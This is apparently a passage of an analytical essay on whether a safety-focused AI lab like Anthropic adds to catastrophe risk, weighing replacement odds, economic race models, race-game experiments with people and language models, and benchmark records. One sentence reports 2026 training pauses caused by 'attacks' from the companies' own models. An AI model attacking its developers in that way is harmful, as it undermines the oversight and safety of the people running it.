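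In the earlier inequality, q is two thirds and m is two points, so the lab's extra care removes about 1.3 points of risk. The third of its work that nobody else would have done adds e, which is about 3.3 points. For the lab to leave total risk unchanged at this replacement rate, the rival would have to be one and a half times as dangerous as the lab. At a replacement rate of 56 percent, the rival would have to be almost 1.8 times as dangerous.

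## Does a new lab take a place or add one?

How much of a lab's work others would have done depends largely on what limits the frontier. In the fixed-slot model, something outside the labs' control sets the number of frontier labs or the total resources they share, so a new lab takes a place or resources that another would have had. In the additive model, a new lab adds its own effort and risk to those of the existing labs. The defence of a safety-motivated lab is strongest if the fixed-slot model is roughly right, because q is then large and e is small.

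When Amazon invested billions of dollars in Anthropic, one defender made a version of the middleman argument, saying that the money would otherwise have gone to a company with no interest in alignment (making AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend). On this view, Anthropic was in effect taxing the money to pay for safety, at a rate the defender very roughly guessed was 50 percent. A critic replied that without Anthropic's founders, Amazon would probably have had no other company remotely competitive with OpenAI to invest in.

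The defender was thinking about money, and the critic was thinking about people. If money was plentiful and the right people were scarce, the critic has the better argument, because the second lab was formed only when those people left OpenAI.

### What would have to be scarce

A single scarce input can make the fixed-slot model true if its supply is capped, frontier labs are ready to use all of it, and nothing can substitute for it. For the additive model to be true, every input must either grow in supply or come from outside the frontier.

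Chips are a good candidate for the scarce input when factories are running at full capacity and the other buyers are also frontier labs. If half of Anthropic's chips would otherwise have gone to banks and online shops, that half adds to the frontier labs' total supply, even though the factories made no extra chips. Large orders can also lead manufacturers to build more factories, so the supply of chips could be nearly fixed over two years but quite flexible over six.

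Electricity is similar. A large data centre needs a site with a lot of power, and building a power station or a grid connection takes time. If another AI company would have taken the same site, the lab has displaced that company. If the lab pays for new power stations, or outbids an aluminium smelter for existing power, it has added to the electricity used for frontier AI.

Capital fits the fixed-slot model only if investors have a set amount of money for frontier AI and would have given Anthropic's share to another lab. Jaan Tallinn, an early investor, argues that venture capital would have funded Anthropic without him, as it funded several other companies started by former OpenAI staff. He thinks the founders might even have got a better valuation, though investors known to care about safety may have helped with early recruitment. Anthropic did raise the money without the cryptographer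 Wei Dai, who refused a chance to invest, partly to avoid signalling approval and partly because a stake might bias him in the company's favour.

Tallinn's view counts against the fixed-slot model. If investors will back any team of prominent AI researchers, Anthropic's fundraising probably didn't leave a rival short of money. Plentiful capital makes each investor easier to replace and a new lab more likely to add to the number of labs than to take another's place.

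For researchers, the main question is where they would have worked otherwise. TIME reported that Amodei and six senior colleagues resigned from OpenAI in late 2020, and that seven more OpenAI employees joined them soon afterwards. Because all fourteen came from a frontier lab, their move added no researchers to the frontier, but it did add a second project with its own funding and its own incentives to move quickly. Nearly all of Anthropic's present staff joined later, so the alternatives open to them matter more. A recruit adds to the number of frontier researchers if they would otherwise have stayed in physics, for example, but not if they would have gone to Google DeepMind.

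A capped supply of chips doesn't strictly cap progress at the frontier, because researchers can also find ways to train models with less computing power. If a new method needs half as much, the same chips can do twice as much training, and rivals may copy the method.

The fixed-slot model seems more plausible for chips and power over a year or two than for capital, or for any resource over a decade. Anthropic has existed since 2021, so it may have taken some chips from rivals in any given year and still have enlarged the industry over the whole period.

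### Four labs that can each cause a catastrophe

Suppose three labs each have an independent 5 percent chance of causing a catastrophe. The chance that none of them causes one is 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95, or 85.7 percent, so the total risk is 14.3 percent. A more careful lab, with a 3 percent chance, then enters the field.

| What the new lab does | Labs at the frontier | Total risk |
|---|---|---|
| Never exists | Three at 5 percent | 14.3 percent |
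| Takes a rival's place | Two at 5 percent, one at 3 percent | 12.5 percent |
| Comes on top of the others | Three at 5 percent, one at 3 percent | 16.8 percent |

Taking a rival's place lowers total risk by 1.8 points, while adding a place raises it by 2.6. Adding has the larger effect because the new lab adds its full 3 percent risk, whereas replacing a rival removes only the two-point difference between their risks. The lab therefore lowers total risk on average only if its chance of taking a place is above about 59 percent.

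That threshold has a simple form. Let r be the new lab's risk and R the risk of the lab it might replace. The new lab lowers total risk if

**p > [r / (1 − r)] / [R / (1 − R)]**

Each bracket is a risk expressed as odds. With r at 3 percent and R at 5 percent, the right side is 0.588. The risks of the remaining labs cancel out, so the threshold doesn't depend on how many rivals the newcomer has. When both risks are small, the threshold is close to r / R. This is the rule from the fossil fuel comparison, with p in place of the replacement rate.

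The threshold depends heavily on how careful the lab is. A lab with a 1 percent risk would need only a 19 percent chance of taking a competitor's place, while one with a 4.5 percent risk would need a chance of almost 90 percent. So a founder who expects to be slightly more careful than the competition would need to be nearly certain of displacing a competitor, which few founders could be.

If the lab is certain to be an addition, its own systems will raise the total however careful it is, since even a 0.1 percent risk adds a little. To lower the total, it would have to make the other labs safer, an effect represented by s. If its influence reduced each of the three rivals' risks from 5 percent to 4, the total with all four labs would be 14.2 percent, just below where it started. Competition could also make the other labs riskier. If the newcomer takes a place but the two remaining rivals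 hurry to keep up with it, and their risks rise from 5 percent to 6, the total is 14.3 percent and the benefit of replacement is lost.

The labs in the example fail independently, which probably overstates the risk of adding one. Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026), in *AI Safety and Competition*, assume that different firms' risks are positively correlated, because developers increasingly rely on the same methods and a small number of underlying models. In the extreme case, every lab's system would fail for the same reason, and the total risk would be that of the riskiest lab. With three labs at 5 percent, the total would be 5 percent, and a 3 percent lab would not change it, whether it replaced one of the three or joined them. Correlation therefore weakens both the case against an extra lab and the case for replacing a lab with a more careful one.

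The example also assumes that a lab can cause a catastrophe without winning the race. In a model of competition between states, *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (2024) finds that a race is more dangerous the more the loser's safety matters compared with the winner's. If only the first very powerful system could cause a catastrophe, a fourth lab that finished last would add no danger of its own, though fear of losing to it might still lead the front-runner to take less care over safety.

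### How an extra competitor changes the others

In this arithmetic, the rivals' risks stay fixed unless someone changes them manually. Economists and other theorists have tried to work out how those risks change with the number of competitors.

Much of this work goes back to *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; journal version 2016). In its model, each team has a capability drawn at random between 0 and a maximum, μ, and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety builds the first AI. If that team chose a safety level of 0.8, there is a 20 percent chance of disaster. The teams' enmity ranges from 0, where they don't mind who wins, to 1, where a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

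Suppose no team knows how capable anybody is, itself included. A team that trims its safety a little improves its chance of winning. The extra danger matters to it only if it wins, and with n equal teams that chance is 1/n. More teams make carelessness cheaper for each of them without reducing what it gains. The chance of disaster works out as

**1 − μ / (n × enmity)**

or zero if that is negative. With μ and enmity both at 1, it is 50 percent for two teams, 67 percent for three and 75 percent for four.

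Adding teams does not always raise the risk, however. Suppose each team knows its own capability but not the others', and enmity is one half. If μ is 1, so that skimping on safety helps a lot, going from two teams to five raises the chance of disaster from 56 to 72 percent. If μ is 6, so that skill matters much more, the risk is already small, and the same change lowers it from 2.1 to 0.5 percent. In this version only weak teams take risks, and with five teams the winner is less likely to be weak.

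*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) comes closer to the fixed-slot model. In its model, firms divide scarce resources between speed, which raises their chance of being first to artificial general intelligence (AGI), and safety, which lowers the chance of "doom" but slows them down. When more firms share the same pool of resources, they put more of it into speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more likely to end in doom.

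The fixed-slot defence requires the number of labs to stay the same, which means that some rival must drop out, or never start, because the new lab exists. It isn't enough to show that Anthropic's chips, money and staff would all have gone to other labs, so that it added nothing to the industry's total. If those labs are all still in the race, the same resources now support one more competitor, and in this model that alone raises the risk.

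The model also has a critical number of firms below which each firm expects to gain from achieving AGI. When there are more firms than that, they race even though they expect AGI to do them more harm than good. Dziuda explained why to UChicago Harris (2026), the public policy school where she and Bueno de Mesquita work. A catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it was in the market, so firms "may as well participate and hope to be the one that wins". Founders who say that AI is coming anyway could be describing their own incentives quite accurately, but it doesn't follow that their joining makes anyone safer.

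Giving each firm more resources always brings AGI sooner, but the effect on safety reverses at the same critical number of firms. With fewer firms, extra resources can make the outcome safer because developers have room to spend on safety as well as speed, while with more firms they make it more dangerous. So an investor who gives more money to a safety-motivated lab could be helping or harming depending on how many competitors it has, even if the lab's own habits never change.

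### When every lab brings its own chips

The economist Li Gan's model in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) is closer to the additive one. Each lab has its own computing power, so a newcomer takes none from the others. Each lab decides how much of that power to spend on making its models more capable. The labs race from AI that can automate machine learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. They compete for a commercial prize, and arriving earlier improves a lab's odds of winning it.

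| Racing labs | Computing power spent on capabilities | Length of the race | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two | 11 percent | 28 months | 53 percent |
| Three | 50 percent | 18 months | 75 percent |
| Four or five | 95 percent | 15 months | 81 percent |

These figures are sensitive to Gan's assumptions and aren't forecasts. He took the 18 months and the 75 percent from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and then chose the value of a head start so that three labs would spend 50 percent on capabilities. The middle row is therefore an input, and only the other two are results. If a head start were half as decisive, three labs would spend only 8 percent on capabilities and the chance of catastrophe would be 49 percent, lower than the table's figure for two labs.

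The increases are more informative than the levels. Going from two labs to three adds 22 points, but a fourth lab adds only 6. With four labs, each has already moved everything it can into capabilities, since Gan holds safety research at 5 percent, so a fifth lab can't make them race any harder. If anything like this is true, the third serious competitor could do far more harm than the fifth.

Gan also divides the danger by the number of labs to isolate the effect of competition, so four labs are together no more dangerous than three working at the same pace. The rise from 75 to 81 percent therefore comes entirely from each lab racing harder. It excludes the danger from a fourth lab's own systems, which is the only danger included in the four-lab arithmetic.

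Gan puts that danger back in an alternative case, where each lab carries a fixed amount of risk at a given pace. A fourth lab then raises the industry's cumulative hazard by a third if nobody changes speed, which would turn a 75 percent chance of catastrophe into about 84 percent. But the labs do change speed. With more competitors, each lab is less likely to win the prize, so the prize matters less to it relative to the value it keeps by surviving. In Gan's calculations, the incentive to race peaks at three labs and then weakens slightly, but not enough to offset the extra lab's risk. Total risk still rises with each added lab in the cases he calculates, from one lab to five. He describes this as a numerical finding, not a general law.

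Polborn (2025) reaches a different answer with a different model in *Competitively Irresponsible*, which begins with the nuclear programmes of the United States and Germany in 1942. He finds that the danger comes from having at least two competitors, and that further competitors make the race less reckless. Polborn has therefore worked on models that give opposite results for the effect of an extra competitor, which is a good reason not to rely on any single one. Still, in most of the later models that deal specifically with AI companies, an extra lab of the same kind raises the risk.

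### A newcomer that is safer than the rest

A safety-motivated lab claims to have different preferences from its competitors, not to be an extra lab "of the same kind." Most of these models cannot represent that claim, because they give every competitor the same preferences and let them differ at most in ability.

| Model | What a newcomer brings | Effect of more competitors | Whether one can be more careful |
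|---|---|---|---|
| Armstrong and colleagues | A team of random ability | Usually more danger | No, the teams differ only in ability |
| Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues | A new claim on the same pool of resources | More danger | Yes, if it is a cautious public project or can bind itself to caution |
| Gan, danger shared | Its own computing power | More danger, from harder racing | Only where one lab commits to slower research |
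| Gan, danger fixed per lab | Its own computing power and its own risk | More danger with one to five labs | Not in the results on the number of labs |
| Polborn | Another player in the race | Less recklessness | Players can value winning differently, but all act alike |

In Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' model, more competition is generally harmful. The most relevant exception is cautious public entry, which can improve welfare in some environments but not all. According to UChicago Harris, a government project that put safety before speed could offer a safer route to AGI and also encourage private firms to be more careful. Anthropic describes its own purpose in similar terms.

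A government can keep funding a slow project for as long as it likes, but Anthropic has to sell its models to pay for its chips. If rivals speed up, it has to follow them or risk losing customers, which makes it much more like the ordinary extra firm that makes the race worse. Welfare also differs from total risk because it includes the benefits of AI, so a public project might improve welfare by delivering those benefits even if the chance of catastrophe barely changed.

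Polborn's result is less encouraging for a careful newcomer. In his model, all players end up choosing the same level of activity, even when some care much more about winning than others, and only the most reckless player determines whether a given level can last. By that logic, a careful lab that replaced a moderately careful one would change little. It would have to displace the most reckless competitor to make much difference, and a new company has no obvious way to choose which competitor it displaces.

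Gan lets one lab differ from the others by committing to slower research, and its rivals then slow down too, but by less. We can learn something from this about restraint by a lab already in the race, but not whether adding a fourth lab that was slow from the start would make the world safer.

Choi and colleagues describe a problem they call "insufficient entry", but their model contains only two existing firms, so the result has no bearing on whether the world needs another frontier lab. "Entry" means releasing a system early instead of testing it privately and releasing it later. If private testing is unreliable, the two firms would earn more in total by both releasing early and learning from experience, but each is tempted to wait and learn from the other's release. The model also assumes that firms can withdraw an unsafe system before it does any further harm, which may be true of a faulty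 chatbot but wouldn't be true of an irreversible catastrophe.

The models are therefore most useful for predicting how competitors react, which the arithmetic leaves out. They give some reason to expect a new lab to make its rivals less careful, which would raise the necessary chance of replacement above 59 percent. A good influence on rivals would lower it. The size of the safety margin has to be estimated from evidence about the companies themselves.

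### When a lab has held back

If rivals quickly fill any gap a lab leaves, the fixed-slot model looks better. If they slow down too, the lab was adding to the race. Only a few such cases exist, and theory gives no single prediction about them.

*Racing to Ruin*, a model of two competing firms, finds that the answer depends on how large the risk is. When the risk is low compared with the profits from further progress, a firm keeps going whatever its rival does. When it is high, a firm wants to stop if and only if the other one stops. Both would then like to stop, but neither wants to go first. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues are more hopeful about going first, and argue that rivals should slow down when one firm can convincingly commit to caution. Such a commitment is hard to make convincing when a firm can resume its work at any time.

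The clearest case is Anthropic's decision to withhold Claude in the summer of 2022, shortly before OpenAI launched ChatGPT. If an early Claude would have caused as much excitement as ChatGPT did, holding it back delayed the boom by about three months. The delay may have been shorter, because Anthropic was a start-up of about 50 people that most of the public had never heard of, and its chatbot might have attracted far less attention.

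According to TIME, the decision to delay probably cost Anthropic billions of dollars. Many people in AI safety took it as a sign that the company put safety ahead of money, which gave Amodei more credibility when he warned about AI. By the time he testified to the US Senate in July 2023, ChatGPT had alerted regulators to a danger he had worried about for years. If that is right, some of the political benefit came from ChatGPT's launch and would have come later without it, which makes it harder to say how much good the delay did.

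The case is fairly strong evidence that other companies can replace a product within months, but much weaker evidence about whether they can replace a lab. OpenAI had already been developing GPT models for years and Anthropic continued to build Claude, so neither lab took the other's place. By March 2024, when Anthropic released Claude 3, it was competing directly with OpenAI and Google and by some measures had the most capable public model. Having three companies with separate models suggests that Anthropic added a lab, but doesn't prove it, because we would see the same three companies if Anthropic had kept a different third company from forming.

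The pauses in the summer of 2026 give little indication of how OpenAI or Anthropic would respond if only the other paused. Both companies stopped some of their training, but each was responding to attacks by its own models, so each had a reason to stop even if its rival had carried on. The pauses do show that leading companies can interrupt their work without losing their place within weeks. OpenAI had started another major training run by the end of August.

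Anthropic's decision that autumn to postpone a training run by at least six weeks is a better test. It seems to have come from Amodei's general view that progress should be slower, and it applied to a model that had not yet been trained and so could not have misbehaved. If OpenAI or Google then postponed a comparable run without an incident of its own, that would be good evidence that restraint spreads. If they kept to their schedules, that would fit the low-risk case in *Racing to Ruin*, but it could also mean that six weeks was too short for anyone to respond.

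Even a clear result would apply to a lab that already exists, and leaving a field differs from entering it. Anthropic had no chips, customers or trained models when it started in 2021, but if it left today, another company could take over much of what it has built. So someone else is probably more likely to fill Anthropic's place now than Anthropic was to take someone else's place when it started.

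Because of this difference, someone could believe both that founding a lab was a mistake and that closing it now would be another. Suppose the careful lab in the example had a 30 percent chance of taking a rival's place when it was founded. Founding it raised the expected risk from 14.3 to 15.5 percent, so its founders should have stayed where they were. Now suppose it turned out to be a fourth lab, which put total risk at 16.8 percent, and that closing it today would leave an 80 percent chance of another 5 percent lab growing up in its place. Closing it would then raise the expected risk to 17.7 percent.

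## How a safety-focused lab could speed up its rivals

A lab can change when everyone's dangerous systems arrive, whether or not it takes a rival's place. In the inequality, a is the number of months by which the lab brings them forward. A safety-motivated lab could do this by making rivals hurry their releases, spreading what it knows, attracting investors to the industry, ordering chips and power, or selling tools that speed up AI research. Each of these also has a delaying effect, so we can't work out a from one of them alone.

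### Hurried releases

Customers can switch from one chatbot or coding assistant to another fairly easily, so a company has to respond quickly when a rival releases a better model. It can release its next model with less testing, or move researchers from long-term projects to the next product.

The research organisation Epoch AI combines many test results into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index, and its list of records gives a rough history of this competition. After OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, no model set a new record for almost a year, until Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus did on 29 February 2024. OpenAI then set two records within 74 days, with GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o. According to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year while today's top models barely survive seven*, the lead has changed hands 17 times since Claude 3 Opus took it, and the median model has held it for about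 seven weeks.

OpenAI set two records soon after Claude 3 Opus beat GPT-4, which is suggestive evidence that Anthropic made it release sooner. But this is one case, and the amounts are small. Claude 3 Opus beat GPT-4 by a third of a point on a scale where GPT-5 scores 150, and OpenAI's two releases raised the record by a little over two points. Google was also releasing new Gemini models in the same months, and OpenAI may have planned both releases before it saw Claude 3 Opus.

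Release dates also cluster. OpenAI released GPT-4o one day before Google updated Gemini 1.5 Pro in May 2024, and Claude Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.3 Codex came out on the same day in February 2026. Companies probably watch each other's launch plans. But training a frontier model takes much longer than a day, so reacting to a rival's plans may move a launch by days or weeks without changing how fast anyone builds. Google and OpenAI also seem to time launches around each other when Anthropic isn't involved.

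The biggest change in pace came from reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before answering. Epoch AI calculates that the record has risen by 14 points a year since OpenAI introduced the first ones in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models that don't use reasoning. Anthropic may have given OpenAI a reason to hurry, but it wasn't the first to release the method.

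An earlier release adds to a only if it also makes later, more dangerous systems arrive sooner, for example by earning money that pays for the next training run. If a rival only skips some testing, the harm belongs under s, because the rival's system is less safe but doesn't arrive earlier. Early release also has some benefits, since outsiders can find a model's faults while it's still fairly weak. A lab can reduce competitive pressure by holding models back, as Anthropic did with the first Claude in 2022 and with its Mythos models in 2026.

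### What people do when they fall behind

Experiments can show how people behave in a simplified race, though they can't show whether OpenAI would have been slower in 2024 without Anthropic. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) recruited people online and paired them as companies developing a technology. In each round, both players simultaneously chose Safe or Unsafe development. Safe moved a player forward one step and Unsafe one and a half. Unsafe also earned the player 1.4 units more that round, whatever the other player did. The race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20 percent chance of ending after each one, so it averaged nine. The player in front at the end won 100 units.

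The winner could suffer a setback and lose everything earned in the race. The chance of a setback rose in proportion to the share of rounds in which the winner had chosen Unsafe, up to a maximum that the researchers set at 10, 60 or 90 percent. With the maximum at 90 percent, two players who always chose Safe could expect about 59 units each if they split the prize, while two who always chose Unsafe could expect about 7.

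The data didn't support the main predictions the researchers had registered in advance. People chose Unsafe about as often when the maximum risk was 90 percent as when it was 60 percent, and a separate test of their willingness to take risks didn't predict how they played.

The finding in the title comes from an exploratory analysis of 2,888 choices by 338 people, in which researchers looked for patterns after collecting the data. The clearest pattern was that players tended to choose Unsafe when their opponent had just chosen it. The fitted coefficients imply that, in a level race, a player with a 50 percent chance of choosing Unsafe after an opponent's Safe move would have about a 65 percent chance after an Unsafe one.

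The evidence about falling behind is weaker than the paper's title implies. When both players had just chosen Safe, being one step ahead would lower a 50 percent chance of choosing Unsafe to about 43 percent. That result was barely statistically significant, and it was no longer significant when the researchers left the player's first move out of the calculation. For players who had just chosen Unsafe against a Safe opponent, being ahead was associated with slightly more unsafe play.

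In *Humans Are More Diverse*, Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026) had language models play the same game. Over the first five rounds, people had chosen Unsafe 56 percent of the time, while the models ranged from 17 percent for GPT-5-nano to 83 percent for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. Claude Sonnet 5 chose it 22 percent of the time and Claude Opus 5 chose it 33 percent, but these results aren't evidence about how Anthropic's managers behave.

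The follow-up also included races with more than two players, which are more relevant to the effect of adding a lab. With three, four and five players, GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe 16, 27 and 22 percent of the time, and GPT-5.4-nano did so 84, 87 and 84 percent of the time. Neither model chose Unsafe steadily more often as the number of players increased. But the payoffs and the length of the instructions also changed with the number of players, so Pham and colleagues don't claim to have isolated the effect of competition.

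The models may also have misunderstood the game. A small model, Qwen2.5-7B, recalled the rules correctly 97 percent of the time when tested but worked out the next state of the race correctly only 22 percent of the time. Other models' choices depended heavily on a sentence describing the company's executive. Changing that description from very cautious to very willing to take risks raised unsafe play by 50 to 98 percentage points.

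The same sentence reversed the apparent effect of falling behind. Without it, GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe 33 percent of the time when it was last and 20 percent when it was leading. With the sentence about a risk-loving executive, it chose Unsafe more often when leading, at 63 percent compared with 50 percent when last. This is probably because players who choose Unsafe move faster and so end up in front. Human winners had also chosen Unsafe more often than losers, by 16 percentage points. It is therefore hard to tell from the order of the players whether their position affected how carefully they played or resulted from it.

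These results apply only partly to companies. Every human participant had one rival, so we can't infer what would happen if a rival disappeared. Participants couldn't drop out, negotiate or lobby for a law. A setback hurt only the player who had taken the risk, whereas an AI catastrophe would hurt everyone.

The game also had no move that was both fast and careful. Participants who wanted to go faster had to choose Unsafe, so the experiment can't test Anthropic's claimed strategy of competing at the frontier while taking more care than its rivals.

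The tendency to copy an opponent is the result most likely to carry over, because it fits findings from many other repeated games. A lab that visibly cuts corners may make its rivals more likely to do the same, and visible restraint may make them more careful.

### Methods that others copy

A new method gives a lab an advantage only until its rivals learn it. They can learn it from a paper, from an employee who changes jobs, or by studying the lab's product. The clearest example of rivals learning from a paper is the 2020 paper on scaling by Anthropic's founders, but it predates the company. If Anthropic has kept to its policy of generally not publishing capabilities research, rivals can learn little about its new methods from its papers.

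Anthropic can't stop people from leaving with what they know. Researchers move in both directions, though, so Anthropic learns from its rivals too. Its founders brought OpenAI's methods with them, and Jacob Coxon had researched training at OpenAI before he joined Anthropic. Each move can speed up the new employer a little. The acceleration term, a, depends on how many of these moves happened only because Anthropic existed.

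Rivals can also train their models on Claude's answers, as Shaya Zarkesh says Chinese developers have done. This mainly helps companies that are behind, because a model's answers are less useful for surpassing that model. In Epoch AI's table from early September 2026, Kimi K3, a leading Chinese model made by Moonshot, was about five points below Claude Fable 5. At 14 points a year, that gap is a little over four months. Copying could shrink such a gap without making the most capable systems arrive sooner. It would add to *a* if the leaders felt less secure as a result and sped up their work.

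Safety methods spread by the same routes, and that benefit counts towards s. Some methods both improve safety and speed up rivals. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, for example, made chatbots better behaved and good enough to sell.

### Money, chips and power

Anthropic's sales show investors that frontier AI can make money. In August 2026 Reuters reported, citing an unnamed source, that the company's annualised revenue had passed $65 billion by the end of July. Annualised revenue projects a recent period's sales over a year, rather than adding up the previous twelve months' sales. Investors who see this figure may put more money into OpenAI or a new start-up as well as into Anthropic.

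ChatGPT had already shown that people wanted the technology. Anthropic added evidence that a second company could succeed, and that businesses would pay a great deal for help with programming. This probably made investors more confident, because a single company's success could have been luck. But it's hard to say how much of investors' later spending depended on Anthropic's example.

Revenue can also come at rivals' expense. If Anthropic's customers would otherwise have spent two thirds of that $65 billion with other AI companies, Anthropic added about $22 billion a year to the industry's sales and took the rest from competitors, who then had less money for their own models. The two-thirds figure is invented, and nobody outside these companies has the data to estimate the real one well.

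Orders for chips work similarly. In the short run they mostly take chips from other buyers, including rivals, but over several years they can enlarge the supply. Nathan Calvin put Anthropic's computing deals at $500 billion, though signed deals can take years to become working data centres.

The formula from the fossil fuel comparison implies that, without Anthropic, other buyers would take e_d / (e_s + e_d) of its chips. Suppose the elasticity of demand (e_d) is 0.8. If supply can hardly respond and its elasticity (e_s) is 0.2, others would take 80 percent of the chips, so only $100 billion of the $500 billion is extra computing power. If manufacturers have time to expand and the elasticity of supply rises to 1.2, others would take 40 percent, and $300 billion is extra. Some of those other buyers wouldn't be AI labs, so the addition to frontier AI is larger than these figures in both cases.

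Electricity follows the same pattern, with power stations in place of factories. The effect of Anthropic's team designing its own chips is less certain. It could make the company less dependent on other suppliers, but somebody still has to manufacture the chips, and a new design doesn't add manufacturing capacity if the factories are full.

### AI that speeds up AI research

Coding models could become the most important channel, because they help people build the next generation of models. Anthropic reported in September 2026 that Claude "led" 26 percent of the company's AI research and development in August, up from under 1 percent in February. Anthropic produced this figure itself, using its own models to rate the work, and included work that people still supervised. Outside evidence so far is mostly about code, which is only one part of research.

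If the 26 percent of research work that Claude led took no time, and everything else took as long as before, research would go about 1.35 times as fast (1 / (1 − 0.26)). Six months would then yield about two extra months of progress. The true gain could be smaller, because people have to check Claude's work and experiments have to wait for chips. It could also be larger, because Claude helps with much of the work that people lead.

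Faster research inside Anthropic makes dangerous systems arrive sooner only if Anthropic is close to building them first, or if its progress makes others hurry. How much Claude speeds up research elsewhere depends on what programmers would use without it. By September 2026 they had a good alternative in OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, which tied with Claude Fable 5.1 on Artificial Analysis's index of coding agents and cost about 60 percent as much (Artificial Analysis, 2026). If Anthropic had withdrawn Claude that month, research elsewhere would probably have slowed very little.

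That doesn't show that Anthropic made no difference. Zarkesh and the Center for AI Safety both think Anthropic's focus on coding drew the industry towards self-improving AI. If they are right, OpenAI might not have had such a good coding model by September without Claude to compete with, and the tie is partly a result of the acceleration. If OpenAI would have found the same market anyway, Zarkesh and the Center overestimate the effect. To tell which is true, we'd need to know when and why OpenAI moved people and chips into coding.

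AI tools that speed up capabilities research can also speed up safety research. Claude, for example, can write the code for a safety experiment as well as for a training run. If both kinds of research go 1.35 times as fast, safety doesn't fall behind capabilities, but lawmakers and courts still have fewer months to act.

### Counting days with Epoch's records

If we remove each record-setting Anthropic model from Epoch AI's table, we can count the days until another company released a model with at least the same score. The scores come from the table's early September edition, except for GPT-6 Astra's score of 167, which Epoch added later. OpenAI began releasing that model on 3 September.

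| Anthropic model | Released | Score | First rival to match it | Days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus | 29 February 2024 | 126.5 | GPT-4 Turbo, 9 April 2024 | 40 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 20 June 2024 | 130.0 | o1-mini, 12 September 2024 | 84 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 5 February 2026 | 155.0 | GPT-5.2 Pro, 11 December 2025 | None |
| Claude Fable 5 | 9 June 2026 | 162.5 | GPT-6 Astra, 3 September 2026 | 86 |

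The table includes Claude Opus 4.6 because it set a record in an earlier edition, which Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) announced in July. In that edition, GPT-5.3 Codex beat it on the day Opus 4.6 came out, so the count is zero either way.

Whether Claude Fable 5 set a record is less certain. When it came out, Epoch scored it one point above OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro, as ProPakistani reported. In the July edition it was 0.3 points behind, so on those scores it set no record and the 86 days no longer count. By September it was 0.8 points ahead again. These differences are much smaller than Epoch's margin of error, since its 90 percent interval for Claude Fable 5 runs from about 159 to 166.

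The three counts don't add up to seven months of acceleration, because once a rival has matched a score, the best available model is no worse without Anthropic's model. A better measure is how much of the increase in the record score Anthropic reached first. The record rose by 36.3 points from GPT-4 to Claude Fable 5. Anthropic's three records accounted for 2.3 of those points, and other companies were first to reach the remaining 34. Averaged over the whole increase, Anthropic's models brought a given score forward by only about five days.

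The five-day figure assumes that rivals would have released the same models on the same dates without Anthropic, so it is not an estimate of a. If OpenAI and Google would have released everything three months later without Anthropic to compete with, a would be about three months, but the calculation would still give five days. It would also give five days if Anthropic's founders would have made OpenAI faster by staying there, in which case a could be negative. The figure is therefore neither an upper nor a lower limit on a.

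Release dates are also a poor guide to when a company gained a capability. Anthropic held back its Mythos models for about four months, and its rivals may have had unreleased models that were just as good. A company can do dangerous research with a model it hasn't released, so the date it first had the model may matter more than the release date.

The calculation still narrows the dispute. Anthropic's models have rarely been far ahead of everyone else's, so if the company has sped up AI by many months, it must have done so mainly by changing what other people did. Evidence from inside its rivals would be more useful here than another table of scores. For example, a memo might show that OpenAI shortened its tests or brought forward a training run because of a Claude release.

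### When there are already many competitors

One reply is that the race is already so crowded that another company hardly changes it. In early August 2026, seven other developers (OpenAI, Moonshot, Alibaba, Google, DeepSeek, Meta and xAI) had a model within nine points of Claude Fable 5 on Epoch AI's index. Nine points is about seven and a half months of progress at the recent pace. Without Anthropic, each of the seven would still have six serious rivals, and might hurry about as much as it does now.

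Theory gives this reply some support. In Li Gan's model, a fourth lab adds much less danger than a third. Fernández Domingos and Han also cite economists' finding that more competition can increase innovation up to a point and then reduce it.

But the number of competitors matters less than how close the nearest one is. OpenAI was the only other company within five points of Claude Fable 5. Without Anthropic's models, OpenAI's best score in the August table would be 4.4 points ahead of Kimi K3, a lead of almost four months. Even in a field of eight, Anthropic's presence eliminated that lead and left OpenAI slightly behind.

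OpenAI might not have used such a lead to slow down. It had a longer lead after GPT-4 and set no new record for almost 13 months, but we don't know whether it was being cautious, struggling to make progress, or busy turning GPT-4 into products. And if it had grown complacent, Google might have caught up and restored the competitive pressure.

The crowded-field reply also fits 2026 better than earlier years. When Claude 3 Opus came out in 2024, Anthropic's main competitors were OpenAI and Google, which would make it the third lab in Gan's model. It is therefore consistent to think that Anthropic adds little pressure today but added a lot when the field was small.

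## How much risk does a lost month add?

To tell whether a lab raises total risk, we have to multiply the number of months lost because of it by v, the chance of catastrophe that each lost month adds, and compare the result with the benefits of a safer lab. If v is a quarter of a percentage point, a year of acceleration adds three points of risk. If v is two points, it adds 24, which is more than the careless company's whole risk in the first invented case.

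Nobody has measured v. AI has never caused a catastrophe of this kind, so we can't compare how often catastrophes happen under fast and slow development. The rate also depends on how much danger a month of safety research removes, and Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, points out that nobody has measured that either. The available figures are rough guesses or come from models that use people's judgements as inputs.

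### From hazard to probability

The hazard is the chance per month that a catastrophe happens, given that it hasn't happened yet. Adding up the hazard over all the months in a period gives the cumulative hazard, H. The probability of a catastrophe during the period is then

**P = 1 − exp(−H)**

where exp(−H), the number 2.718 raised to the power −H, is the chance of getting through the period safely. A hazard of 1 percent a month for a year gives an H of 0.12 and a probability of 11.3 percent. The probability is a little below 12 percent because the catastrophe can happen only once. For small risks H and P are nearly equal, but for large ones they are far apart. An H of 1.39 gives a probability of 75 percent.

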